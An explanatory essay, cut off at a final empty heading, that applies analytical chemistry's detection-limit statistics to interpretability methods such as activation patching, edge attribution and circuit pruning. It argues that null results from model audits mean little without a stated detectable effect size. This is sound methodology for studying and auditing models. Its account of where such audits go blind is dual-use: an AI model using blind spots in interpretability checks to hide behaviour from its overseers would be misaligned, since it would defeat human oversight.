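# Detection limits for interpretability methods, and the small distributed effects they miss

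## How interpretability methods decide which parts of a model matter

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behaviour through the computation inside it. A language model takes in text and gives every possible next word a score. It computes these scores using thousands of interacting parts, whose settings come from training rather than from a designer, and only some of the parts affect any given behaviour. To find those, researchers measure each part's contribution and include only the parts with large measured contributions in the explanation. Many of them hope to use the same methods to check models for dangerous behaviour. For that purpose, the discarded parts deserve attention too, because finding nothing is reassuring only if the search could have detected a contribution large enough to matter.

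### Components, effects and circuits

Much of the early work used one small model, GPT-2 small (released by OpenAI in 2019), and one simple task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, which they called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

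GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each contains twelve attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position. Each head and MLP takes the running sum of earlier outputs as input and adds its own output to it. A component is any part of the model that researchers can intervene on separately: a head, a single neuron, or an edge, which carries one part's output to a later part. The model has 144 heads but more than 32,000 edges.

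A component's causal effect is the average change in a chosen output measure, here the logit difference, when we replace its activity and let the rest of the network run. A circuit is the subset of components that a method keeps as its explanation of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads by hand. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce attention to John, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

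### Activation patching

The standard way to measure a causal effect is activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. In the running example, it works as follows.

1. Pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one of the same form. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" will do, because neither Mary nor John is then the repeated name and the model finds them about equally likely.
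2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activity of every component.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the chosen component's activity with the saved version and let everything downstream respond.
4. Subtract the logit difference of an untouched clean run from the logit difference of the patched run.

Repeating this over many pairs gives the effect as an average, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write in essentially this form:

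$$I(n)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\Big[L\big(M(x \mid n\leftarrow n(x'))\big)-L\big(M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the component, *x* the clean prompt, *x′* the corrupted prompt, *M* the model and *L* the output measure. The arrow stands for the overwriting in step 3. If the logit difference is 3.5 on a clean run and 3.1 after patching one head, the effect for that pair is −0.4. The minus sign means that the head had been increasing the logit difference. Some papers, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), subtract in the opposite order. A component's importance is usually the absolute value of its average effect across pairs.

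The effect size depends on the prompts, the direction of patching and the output measure, which the formula does not specify. It is hard to interpret without knowing all three. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so a head that registers "a name belongs here" will show no effect, because both prompts have names in the same places. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions of patching provide different evidence. Breaking the clean behaviour by patching from the corrupted run into the clean one is evidence that a component was necessary, while restoring it by patching the other way is evidence that the component was sufficient. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that results could differ widely depending on the output measure and the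 kind of corruption.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and every pair of prompts. That is feasible for 144 heads. But Kramár and colleagues, who treat each neuron at each position as a separate component, count 2.7 billion to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

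Attribution methods avoid the cost by estimating all the effects at once. They treat the output as if it changed in a straight line as a component's activity moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. The estimated effect is then the distance moved times the slope at the starting point:

$$\hat I(n;x,x')=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(M(x))}{\partial n}$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass give the activities and slopes, respectively, for every component at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). The approximation can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they found that the estimates correlated weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the true effects.

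Overestimates waste effort, but the more serious risk is missing a component because its effect was underestimated. The worst underestimates occur when the gradient at the clean prompt is close to zero, which makes the score close to zero too. For example, a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one word will hardly respond to a small change, although fully swapping in the corrupted activity might redirect it entirely.

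Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Instead of one slope they average several, taken at points along the line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. For an edge from *u* to *v* the score is

$$\hat I_{\mathrm{IG}}(u\to v)=(a'_u-a_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\big)}{\partial v}$$

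where *a* and *a′* are the outputs of *u* on the two prompts, *e* and *e′* are the numerical encodings of the prompts themselves, and the derivative is with respect to the input of *v*. If the slope is flat at the clean end but steep somewhere along the way, the average can pick it up. Five steps were enough in their tests. EAP-IG remains in use: *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets out both formulas for whole components, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the output measure.

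### From scores to a circuit

Scores do not make a circuit until someone decides where to cut. The best-known early procedure is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts from the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activity with its value on the corrupted prompt, and checks how much further the output has moved from the full model's. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. With *G* for the full model, *H* for what remains of it so far and *H*<sub>new</sub> for *H* without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good if

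$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\mathrm{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

and otherwise keeps it. The pruning threshold τ is a number the researcher picks. Because each test takes place in a network that earlier deletions have already thinned out, the order of testing can matter, as Conmy and colleagues found on one of their tasks.

The number of edges ACDC keeps depends heavily on τ. On the Python documentation model, which has 1,377 edges, it kept 258 at τ = 0.005 and 34 at τ = 0.095, and the divergence from the full model rose from 0.33 to 1.2. On the indirect-object task, a run at τ = 0.0575 with whole heads as units kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. A run at τ = 0.00398 kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including connections between "negative" heads, which make the right name less likely, and several heads that the hand-made circuit lacks. With the logit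 difference in place of the divergence, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because removing them improves the score.

The simpler alternative, which Syed and colleagues adopted, is to rank all edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*. Whereas a threshold fixes the smallest effect that survives and lets the size of the circuit vary, top-*k* selection fixes the size, so whether an edge survives depends on how many others have larger effects. Neither cut-off is based on an estimate of how precisely the effects were measured. Ranking can also leave edges that connect to nothing, so Hanna and colleagues select edges with a greedy search instead. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) reports that a greedy builder which keeps the circuit connected raised EAP-IG's overall faithfulness score on the indirect-object task by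 0.81.

Faithfulness is the usual test of the finished circuit. One runs the model on clean prompts, corrupts everything outside the circuit, and computes

$$f=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

where *m* is the circuit's logit difference (or other measure), *b* the full model's on clean prompts and *b′* the full model's on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. By a slightly different calculation the 26-head circuit reached 87% of the full logit difference. Success by these standards leaves room for a good deal of unexplained behaviour.

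A high score doesn't prove that little is missing from a circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced circuit that left out the negative heads and the heads that stand in for the name movers. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit. Presumably the effects of the omitted stand-in heads and negative heads roughly cancelled out.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MIB* to compare methods without settling on one cut-off. It computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results. EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching of every edge has no approximation error, but it did not always score best. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, its circuits missed perfect faithfulness by an average of 0.49, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact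 patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not reliably predict the effect of removing many.

ACDC, which searches slowly, one edge at a time, is now mostly a historical reference point. Current work uses EAP-IG, masks trained by gradient descent to switch off unneeded edges, and circuits built from learned components.

### Learned components

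Heads and neurons are built into a model's architecture, and they often mix several functions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns other units. It rewrites a layer's activity as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary, and is trained to use only a few at a time. One common type allows a fixed number of active features per input, often between 32 and 150, and whatever the rest would have contributed becomes part of the reconstruction error. A transcoder uses similar features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In cross-layer transcoders, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, and researchers now use them to trace circuits for single prompts. Barez and colleagues note that when transcoders replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the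 prompts. In *MIB*, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons at locating specific variables in a computation.

### Four ways to lose a real contributor

A component can contribute to a behaviour and still be left out of the circuit because its effect is small. In the Python documentation model, a cut-off of τ = 0.095 excluded one head that the original analysts had described as supporting but inessential, while a cut-off of τ = 0.005 included it. That head's effect was large enough to measure, but a smaller effect may be impossible to tell from noise at any cut-off. Measurement science formally defines the boundary between measurable effects and noise as a detection limit.

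When one component is disabled, another may compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. This self-repair makes a component's measured effect smaller than its ordinary contribution, and averaging over more prompts will not correct the error. In a toy network where either of two heads could do the task alone, ACDC deleted the first one it tested and kept the other.

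Effects can also cancel across inputs. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Attribution methods often guard against this by taking the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, but this also stops random errors from cancelling. Kramár and colleagues describe a separate problem within a single input, where a component's direct effect opposes its effect through later layers. A small error in the gradient can then shrink the estimate to a tiny fraction of the true effect. Their AtP* method is designed to prevent this.

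Finally, the part of the model that matters may not match the units being tested. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. If a computation uses a direction spread across hundreds of neurons, patching them one by one shows only a small part of the effect each time. Learned features have a similar problem. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed its role. Patching the general feature there would show no effect, even if the model uses the first letter.

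## How measurement science defines a detection limit

Analytical chemists studied how to detect small effects long before anyone looked for circuits in neural networks. When a laboratory tests pig's liver for a banned growth promoter, the true concentration may well be zero, but the instrument still produces a reading, and a second test of the same liver produces a slightly different one. The chemists must decide how high a reading has to be before they report the substance, which they call the analyte. They also need to know whether their test would have found an illegal dose. For years, many laboratories used a single number to answer these two separate questions.

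### Two questions and three limits

*The edge of reason* (Analytical Methods Committee, Royal Society of Chemistry, 2019) distinguishes two values. The first is the level at which a result would be surprising if the sample were a blank, meaning a material free of the analyte. Chemists compare readings with this value. The second is the amount of analyte a sample must contain for its results to exceed the first value reliably. It is a true concentration, which nobody can observe directly.

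By 1962 radiochemists were using statistical tests to decide whether they had detected radioactivity, but they did not agree on terms or methods, according to EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter of a US manual for radioactivity laboratories. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), applied eight published definitions of the detection limit to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source with a 10% efficient detector and a background of 20 counts a minute. The largest resulting limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* reproduces the comparison.

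Currie proposed three limits instead. The critical level is the measured value above which one declares a detection. The detection limit is the smallest true amount that will exceed the critical level with a stated probability. The quantification limit is the smallest true amount that one can measure with a chosen precision, usually 10%. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995) later set out the scheme as the official recommendation of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC).

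### Deriving the limits

Suppose that repeated readings of a blank follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ<sub>B</sub>. The chemist subtracts an estimate of the blank from the sample's reading, and the difference is the net signal. Both numbers contain noise. If the estimate is the average of *n* blank readings, the net signal of a sample without analyte has the standard deviation

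$$\sigma_0=\sigma_B\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

When the blank has been measured many times, σ<sub>0</sub> is practically equal to σ<sub>B</sub>, and chemists call the blank "well known". When each sample has only one blank reading, called a paired blank, σ<sub>0</sub> is √2 times σ<sub>B</sub>.

The critical level *L*<sub>C</sub> follows from the rate of false alarms, α, that the laboratory will accept. Writing *S* for the true net signal and *Ŝ* for the measured one,

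$$\Pr(\hat S>L_C \mid S=0)=\alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_C=z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0=1.645\,\sigma_0$$

The number 1.645 comes from IUPAC's default of α = 0.05, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time.

The detection limit *L*<sub>D</sub> also depends on the rate of misses, β, which IUPAC sets at 0.05 too:

$$\Pr(\hat S\le L_C \mid S=L_D)=\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_D=L_C+z_{1-\beta}\,\sigma_D=3.29\,\sigma_0$$

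σ<sub>D</sub> is the standard deviation of the net signal when the true amount equals the detection limit, and the last step assumes that it is the same as for a blank. The detection limit is therefore the sum of two equal margins, one that keeps most blanks below the critical level and one that keeps most samples at the detection limit above it. At the quantification limit, the standard deviation is a tenth of the signal, so *L*<sub>Q</sub> = 10σ<sub>0</sub> if the noise is constant. In units of σ<sub>B</sub>, the critical level, detection limit and quantification limit are 1.645, 3.29 and 10 for a well-known blank, and 2.33, 4.65 and 14.1 for a paired one.

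These multiples hold only under their assumptions. If the standard deviation grows by 0.04 for every unit of signal, the detection limit rises slightly, to 3.52σ<sub>0</sub>, but the quantification limit rises much more, to 16.67σ<sub>0</sub>. Having too few blank readings has a larger effect. With only five to estimate the noise from, the critical level becomes 2.13 times the estimated standard deviation, and the true detection limit could be as high as 9.65 times that estimate (the upper bound at 95% confidence). Currie estimates that it takes about 50 readings to determine the standard deviation to within 10%. This is why the IUPAC recommendation defines the limits by the two probability statements and warns against defining them as fixed multiples of the blank's noise.

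### A counting example

Radioactive decays occur at random, so counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For example, a sample and a paired blank might be counted for the same length of time, with an expected background of 100 counts in each. If the sample has no radioactivity of its own, both counts have a variance of 100. The net count, which is the difference between them, then has a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of 14.1. The critical level is 1.645 × 14.1, or about 23 net counts.

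Radioactivity in the sample adds noise as well as signal. For a true net count *S* the variance is *S* + 200, so the detection limit has to satisfy

$$L_D=L_C+1.645\sqrt{L_D+200}$$

Subtracting *L*<sub>C</sub> and squaring both sides gives *L*<sub>D</sub> = 1.645² + 2*L*<sub>C</sub> = 2.71 + 46.5, or about 49 net counts.

Suppose a sample's true net count is 30. Its results average 30 with a standard deviation of √230, or 15.2. The critical level is 0.44 standard deviations below that average, so the laboratory will declare a detection about 67% of the time. The same calculation gives 18% for a true net count of 10 and 86% for 40. At 200 the standard deviation is 20, a tenth of the count, so 200 is the quantification limit.

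Counting for longer lets the laboratory detect weaker samples. If it counts both sample and blank four times as long, the background rises to 400 counts and the detection limit to 96, which is only 24 per period. The sample that gave 30 counts per period now gives 120 in all, and the laboratory will detect it 99% of the time. Repetition reduces only random error, however, and Currie cautions that an unsuspected systematic error does not shrink.

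The formula breaks down when counts are very low. In an EPA example, the blank averages 0.693 counts. A quarter of the time, the blank reads zero and an equally inactive sample reads at least one. The formula then gives a critical level of zero, so more than 25% of inactive samples trigger a false alarm, whatever α the laboratory chose. The formula works well once the blank count reaches about 100.

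### The trouble with three sigma

An older and still familiar rule, which goes back to H. Kaiser's work on spectrochemical analysis, sets the detection limit at three standard deviations of the blank (3σ). The limit was meant to describe what a method could detect, but chemists also came to use it as the value a result had to exceed. If a sample contains exactly 3σ of analyte, its results scatter evenly around 3σ, so half of them fall below the limit and the laboratory doesn't report a detection. Currie puts the rule's false alarm rate at about 0.15% and its miss rate at the supposed detection limit at 50%.

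A laboratory that wants very few false alarms can keep its decision threshold at 3σ if it reports a detection limit of about 4.6σ. If it accepts 5% false alarms, it can lower the threshold to 1.645σ and report a limit of 3.29σ. A result of 2.5σ then counts as a detection even though it is below the detection limit. The limit refers to the true amount in a sample, and a sample with a true amount near the limit can easily give a result of 2.5σ.

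US federal regulations on chemical contaminants added to the confusion by defining a "method detection limit" as the lowest concentration that a laboratory can report with 99% confidence that the true value is above zero. As EPA points out, this limit is a critical level, although laboratories also use it to describe what their methods can detect.

Some instruments apply a cut-off that is unrelated to the noise. Currie mentions hardware and software thresholds that screen out small signals, much as a pruning threshold does in circuit discovery. Such a cut-off acts as the critical level, and the detection limit rises with it. If software in the counting example ignored every net count up to 60, false alarms would almost disappear, but the detection limit would rise from 49 to about 88 even though the noise was unchanged.

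### The same limits under other names

Clinical laboratories speak of a limit of blank and a limit of detection. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the formulas as

$$\text{LoB}=\text{mean}_{\text{blank}}+1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{blank}}$$

$$\text{LoD}=\text{LoB}+1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{low-concentration sample}}$$

The limit of blank corresponds to the critical level, except that the chemist compares it with the reading itself rather than with the net signal. The second formula requires measurements of samples that contain a little of the analyte. Laboratories used to skip that step and measure only a blank, some 20 times, taking the mean plus two standard deviations (or three, four or even ten) as the limit of detection. They had no evidence that a low concentration would produce a distinguishable signal. Armbruster and Pry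 quote an earlier criticism that this practice "defines only the ability to measure nothing". They recommend 60 measurements for a manufacturer establishing the limits and 20 for a laboratory checking them. They also prefer raw signals, because many analysers convert every low reading to zero, which distorts the spread of the blanks.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worded its *Capability of detection* (1997) to apply beyond chemistry. The standard covers any difference between a system's actual state and its "basic state", such as the amount of a substance in a mixture, the energy coming from a source or the distortion of a structure. Terminology still varies between fields.

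| Field | Measured value that counts as a detection | Smallest true amount reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| IUPAC | critical value or critical level | detection limit |
| ISO 11843 | critical value | minimum detectable value |
| Clinical laboratories | limit of blank | limit of detection |
| ISO 11929 (ionising radiation) | decision threshold | detection limit |
| EU residue rules | CCα | CCβ |

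This table leaves out some of the confusion over terminology. The Analytical Methods Committee notes that a later IUPAC publication recommended calling the critical value the detection limit, the usage Currie had tried to end.

### Reporting a result of "not detected"

In the counting example, a net count of 12 is below the critical level, so the laboratory has not detected any activity. The sample may still be active, since the test would miss a true net count of 30 a third of the time. The laboratory can say with at least 95% confidence that the true net count is below 49, because a larger true count would nearly always have produced a measurement above the critical level. Readers need that figure to judge how sensitive the test was.

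The omission has practical consequences. The Analytical Methods Committee's *What should be done with results below the detection limit?* (2001) describes a laboratory that finds a prohibited substance using the best available equipment. A second laboratory, whose older instruments have a higher detection limit, tries to confirm the finding and reports "not detected". The authorities treat the finding as unconfirmed and take no action, although the two results are compatible. The committee adds that this happens in practice.

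It ranks "not detected" as the worst way to report a low result and "less than the detection limit" as the next worst. Substituting a fixed value, such as half the limit, is a little better. The measured value with its uncertainty is best, because a reader can derive any of the others from it. The measured value can also give a tighter bound. If the net count in the example is 5, the true count is below about 30 at 95% confidence, whereas reporting against the detection limit gives only "less than 49".

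Censoring low results does the most harm when the results are averaged. Suppose that many samples from one site each have a true net count of 10, and that each has its own paired blank. About 82% of the results will be non-detects. Yet the average of 100 uncensored results would be close to 10, with a standard error of about 1.4, which clearly shows that the site is radioactive. Recording the non-detects as zero lowers the average to about 5.6, and leaving them out raises it to about 31. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, warns that substituted values can hide real differences and trends or create false ones. Rounding negative results up to zero also distorts the average. About half of all blanks give a net signal below zero, so rounding raises their average and shrinks their spread, which can make a clean set of samples look contaminated.

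Practitioners agree that laboratories should keep the uncensored numbers, but they differ on what to report to customers. EPA tells laboratories to report every result as obtained, including negative ones, and never to write "less than" the minimum detectable concentration. The Analytical Methods Committee thinks negative results are rarely suitable for customers and would let the contract determine the reporting format, as long as the laboratory explains how it edited the data.

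There is also disagreement over whether each sample should have its own detection limit. Opponents regard the limit as a property of the method, and fear that readers will wrongly compare results with it. Supporters reply that interference, sample size and losses vary between samples. A sample-specific limit can show, for instance, that a failed search was too insensitive and needs repeating. The supporters seem to have the better case where conditions vary a lot, since a typical limit could then be badly wrong for a particular sample. Thompson, in *Do we really need detection limits?*, objects to splitting concentrations in two at an arbitrary point, and would rather consider a measurement's uncertainty together with its fitness for purpose.

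### Blanks, spikes and recovery

So far the limits have been in counts, but a customer wants a concentration. The chemist converts counts to concentration by dividing by the number of counts per unit of concentration, which depends on the counting time, the sample size, the detector's efficiency and the fraction of the analyte that survives preparation. If that fraction falls by half, the smallest detectable concentration doubles, even though the detector hasn't changed.

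The rest of the sample, called its matrix, can also change the signal. Silver in photographic waste may give a weaker signal than the same amount in clean water, in which case a calibration done in clean water will understate the amount of silver. Chemists check for such matrix effects by spiking, or adding a known amount of analyte to a portion of the real sample. The recovery is the resulting increase in the measured amount divided by the amount added. If a spike of 100 units raises the result by only 60, the recovery is 60%, and a detection limit of 5 units in clean water corresponds to about 8 in the waste, assuming equal noise. With several spikes of different sizes, the chemist can fit a line to the results and extrapolate back to estimate how much silver the sample originally contained. This corrects for a matrix that changes the signal in proportion to the amount of silver, but not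 for one that adds a constant background, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

An ideal blank contains no analyte but has the same matrix and interfering substances as the samples, and goes through every step of the procedure. Pure water run through the instrument picks up none of the contamination from reagents and glassware. Currie says the most serious pitfall in the subject is neglecting the size and variability of the overall blank, because this can make the stated detection limit far too low. Repeated readings of one prepared sample capture only the instrument's noise, so they are a poor substitute for separate measurements. The Analytical Methods Committee warns that if results vary mostly from day to day, a limit calculated from a single day's repeats may be a severe underestimate.

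A laboratory can check a stated detection limit by spiking a set of samples at that level and counting how many it misses. EPA works through a case with ten spiked samples and three misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, three or more misses would occur with a probability of only 0.0115, so the stated limit must be too low. Passing the test means less than failing it, because a poor method can pass by chance. At a 10% significance level, the laboratory passes if it misses no more than one of the ten samples, and a method that really misses one in five would pass 38% of the time. Sometimes it is enough to know that the limit lies below a level that matters, and a part of ISO's *Capability of detection* provides a test for that without estimating the limit.

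The spiked samples have to resemble real ones, including their interferences, or the check will be too easy. They should also be hard to recognise. Currie remarks that an analyst can spot samples sent in from outside by their look or timing and may then, perhaps without realising it, treat them with extra care.

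## The smallest causal effect a method can detect

Currie's definitions apply to neural networks with few changes. The detection limit becomes the smallest true causal effect that a method will distinguish from zero with a stated probability. Researchers can calculate it from the spread of their measurements, often before they start searching.

### Matching the laboratory to the network

| In the laboratory | In the network |
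|---|---|
| Sample | One component of a particular model |
| True concentration | The component's average effect over all prompt pairs of the kind under study |
| Single reading | Its effect on one prompt pair |
| Replicate | A fresh prompt pair of the same kind |
| Blank | A replacement of activity that has no average effect |
| Matrix | The rest of the network |
| Calibration curve | Attribution scores plotted against exact patching effects |

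Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the effect on one prompt pair as a random draw that depends on the clean prompt and on the source of the replacement activity. They want to estimate the average effect over the whole population of pairs, and the average over the tested pairs is only an estimate of it.

The comparison with chemistry is weakest for repeated measurements. A chemist who tests the same liver twice gets two different readings, whereas a network run twice on the same prompts gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences. If a claim concerns only the 100 prompts tested, exact patching has no sampling error. Noise enters when the claim extends to untested prompts. It comes from the choice of prompts, the choice of replacement activity and, in attribution methods, the approximation. Méloux and colleagues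 found that even exact effects vary widely from one input to the next, so the choice of prompts alone matters a good deal.

Overwriting a component with its own clean activity changes nothing on any prompt, so as a blank it has no spread and is useless for setting a critical level. A better blank disturbs the network much as the real intervention does but has no average effect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, used random directions as a blank in a study of refusal in the model OLMo-3-7B. Swapping the full activity between paired requests changed a refusal score by −0.0833 on average, while swapping only the part along three random directions changed it by −0.0005.

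Unlike a chemical matrix, the rest of the network also reacts to the measurement, because other heads can compensate for a patched one. But calibration is easier than in chemistry. Exact patching needs no calibration curve because it directly measures the quantity of interest, the change in the logit difference. Attribution scores do need a curve, which researchers can obtain by patching some of the components exactly.

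### The limit for one component

Suppose that a component's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ, and that researchers average it over *n* independent prompts. The average has a standard error of σ/√*n*, which takes the place of σ<sub>0</sub> in Currie's derivation. With α again the false alarm rate and β the miss rate,

$$L_C=z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad L_D=\left(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

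For example, if σ is 0.2 logits and *n* is 100, the standard error is 0.02. If both error rates are 5%, the critical level is 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.033 logits and the detection limit is 0.066. The test will detect a true effect of 0.05 about 80% of the time and one of 0.02 about 26% of the time. Halving the limit takes four times as many prompts, and lowering it to 0.01 takes about 4,300 prompts in total.

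These numbers assume that the researchers know which sign to expect. If they would accept an effect in either direction, the critical level uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and rises to 0.039, and the detection limit rises to 0.072.

The calculation can prevent a null result from being misread. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) examines how supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or further training on example answers, changes a model's internal activity. In one test, the critical level was two standard deviations of the noise, about three times fine-tuning's effect on general text. An effect that small would exceed the critical level only about 9% of the time. A positive control did not stand out from the noise either. The paper therefore calls the test uninformative and draws no conclusion from the null result.

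A detection limit is less useful for comparing two effects, because nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of it. The comparison should instead test the difference or ratio between them and account for its uncertainty. With 11 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson detected an influence on refusal from one partial swap of activity but not from another, and at first concluded that the two differed in kind. With 23 pairs, a direct test of the two effects against each other did not support that conclusion.

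### Searching thousands of components

So far we have tested a single component chosen in advance. A search through 30,000 irrelevant edges, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, would flag about 1,500 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/30,000, or one in 600,000, for each edge. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to at most 5%. The *z* value for false alarms rises from 1.645 to 4.65, which in the example raises the critical level to 0.093 and the detection limit to 0.126. If the true effect is 0.066, the single test would detect it 95% of the time, but the corrected search would detect it only 9% of the time.

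The penalty grows slowly with the size of the search. The detection limit is about 0.10 when testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and about 0.165 when testing the 2.7 billion neuron positions that Kramár and colleagues counted in Chinchilla. Raising the number of prompts from 100 to 366 brings the limit for 30,000 edges back to 0.066.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when many edges matter. One alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flagged components. If it flags 1,000 of 30,000 edges, the cut-off for each edge is 0.05 × 1,000/30,000, and the detection limit in the example is about 0.092. The procedure helps only when many edges produce strong evidence. If all the effects are tiny, it flags few edges and the cut-off stays close to Bonferroni's.

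All these figures assume that the average of 100 effects follows a normal distribution, even at odds of one in 600,000. Estimating σ from the same 100 prompts already raises the corrected critical level from 0.093 to about 0.099. A few prompts with very large effects could raise it much further. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, allows for this in a formula for models trained on gene activity in single cells. The number of cells needed to detect an average effect μ is

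$$n^{*}=\frac{\tau^{2}\sigma^{2}}{\mu^{2}}\,\left(z_{1-\alpha/(2m)}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^{2}$$

where *m* is the number of tests and 1 − β, the probability of detecting a true effect, is called the power. The factor τ is 1 for well-behaved noise and larger when extreme values are common. The 2 in α/(2*m*) allows for effects of either sign. Solving for μ turns the formula into a detection limit:

$$|\mu|_{\min}=\frac{\tau\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\left(z_{1-\alpha/(2m)}+z_{1-\beta}\right)$$

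For the 30,000 edges at 95% power, this gives a detection limit of 0.129 when τ = 1 and 0.257 when τ = 2. The number of prompts needed to reach a given limit grows with the square of τ.

Kendiukhov used the formula to compare two sources of evidence. With well-behaved noise, signals from interventions required 44.4% as many cells as signals from attention patterns, but this advantage disappeared when τ exceeded 3. The comparison is rough because the estimates from real data had wide confidence intervals.

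The smallest detectable effect also depends on the chosen power. The same study reports a minimum detectable difference of 0.079 standard deviations for 1,251 gene perturbations, which matches a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. At the 95% power that chemists use, the minimum for the same data would be 0.102 standard deviations.

### When the spread shrinks with the effect

The worked example kept the spread at 0.2 logits regardless of the true effect. A fixed spread suits chemistry, where instruments are noisy even when there is nothing to measure. A network has no such instrument, and an edge with little influence on the output may have a similarly small influence on every prompt, which would make the spread small too.

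Suppose instead that the spread is always *c* times the average effect. The size of the effect then cancels out of the calculation, and the number of prompts needed is

$$n=c^2\left(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2$$

If the spread is twice the effect, a single test needs about 43 prompts and the search through 30,000 edges needs about 160, whether the effect is 0.1 logits or 0.001. If the spread is instead constant at 0.2 logits, the search needs about 160 prompts to detect an effect of 0.1 logits, 16,000 for 0.01 and 1.6 million for 0.001.

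Measurements on GPT-2 small fall between the two assumptions. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched groups of heads on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The logit difference fell by 1.44 ± 0.08 when they patched the heads outside the 26-head circuit, by 3.68 ± 0.15 when they patched all 144 heads, and by 4.75 ± 0.14 when they patched only the circuit. These 95% intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.3, 2.4 and 2.3 logits between prompts. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.9 times the smallest effect but half the largest. Single edges with tiny effects may behave differently from these large groups.

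If small effects do have small spreads, pruning thresholds remove them from circuits, not sampling noise. For example, an edge with an average effect of 0.01 and a spread of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.0006 after 1,000 prompts, so it almost certainly contributes. A pruning threshold of 0.05 will still discard it.

### Sampling noise, approximation error and the pruning threshold

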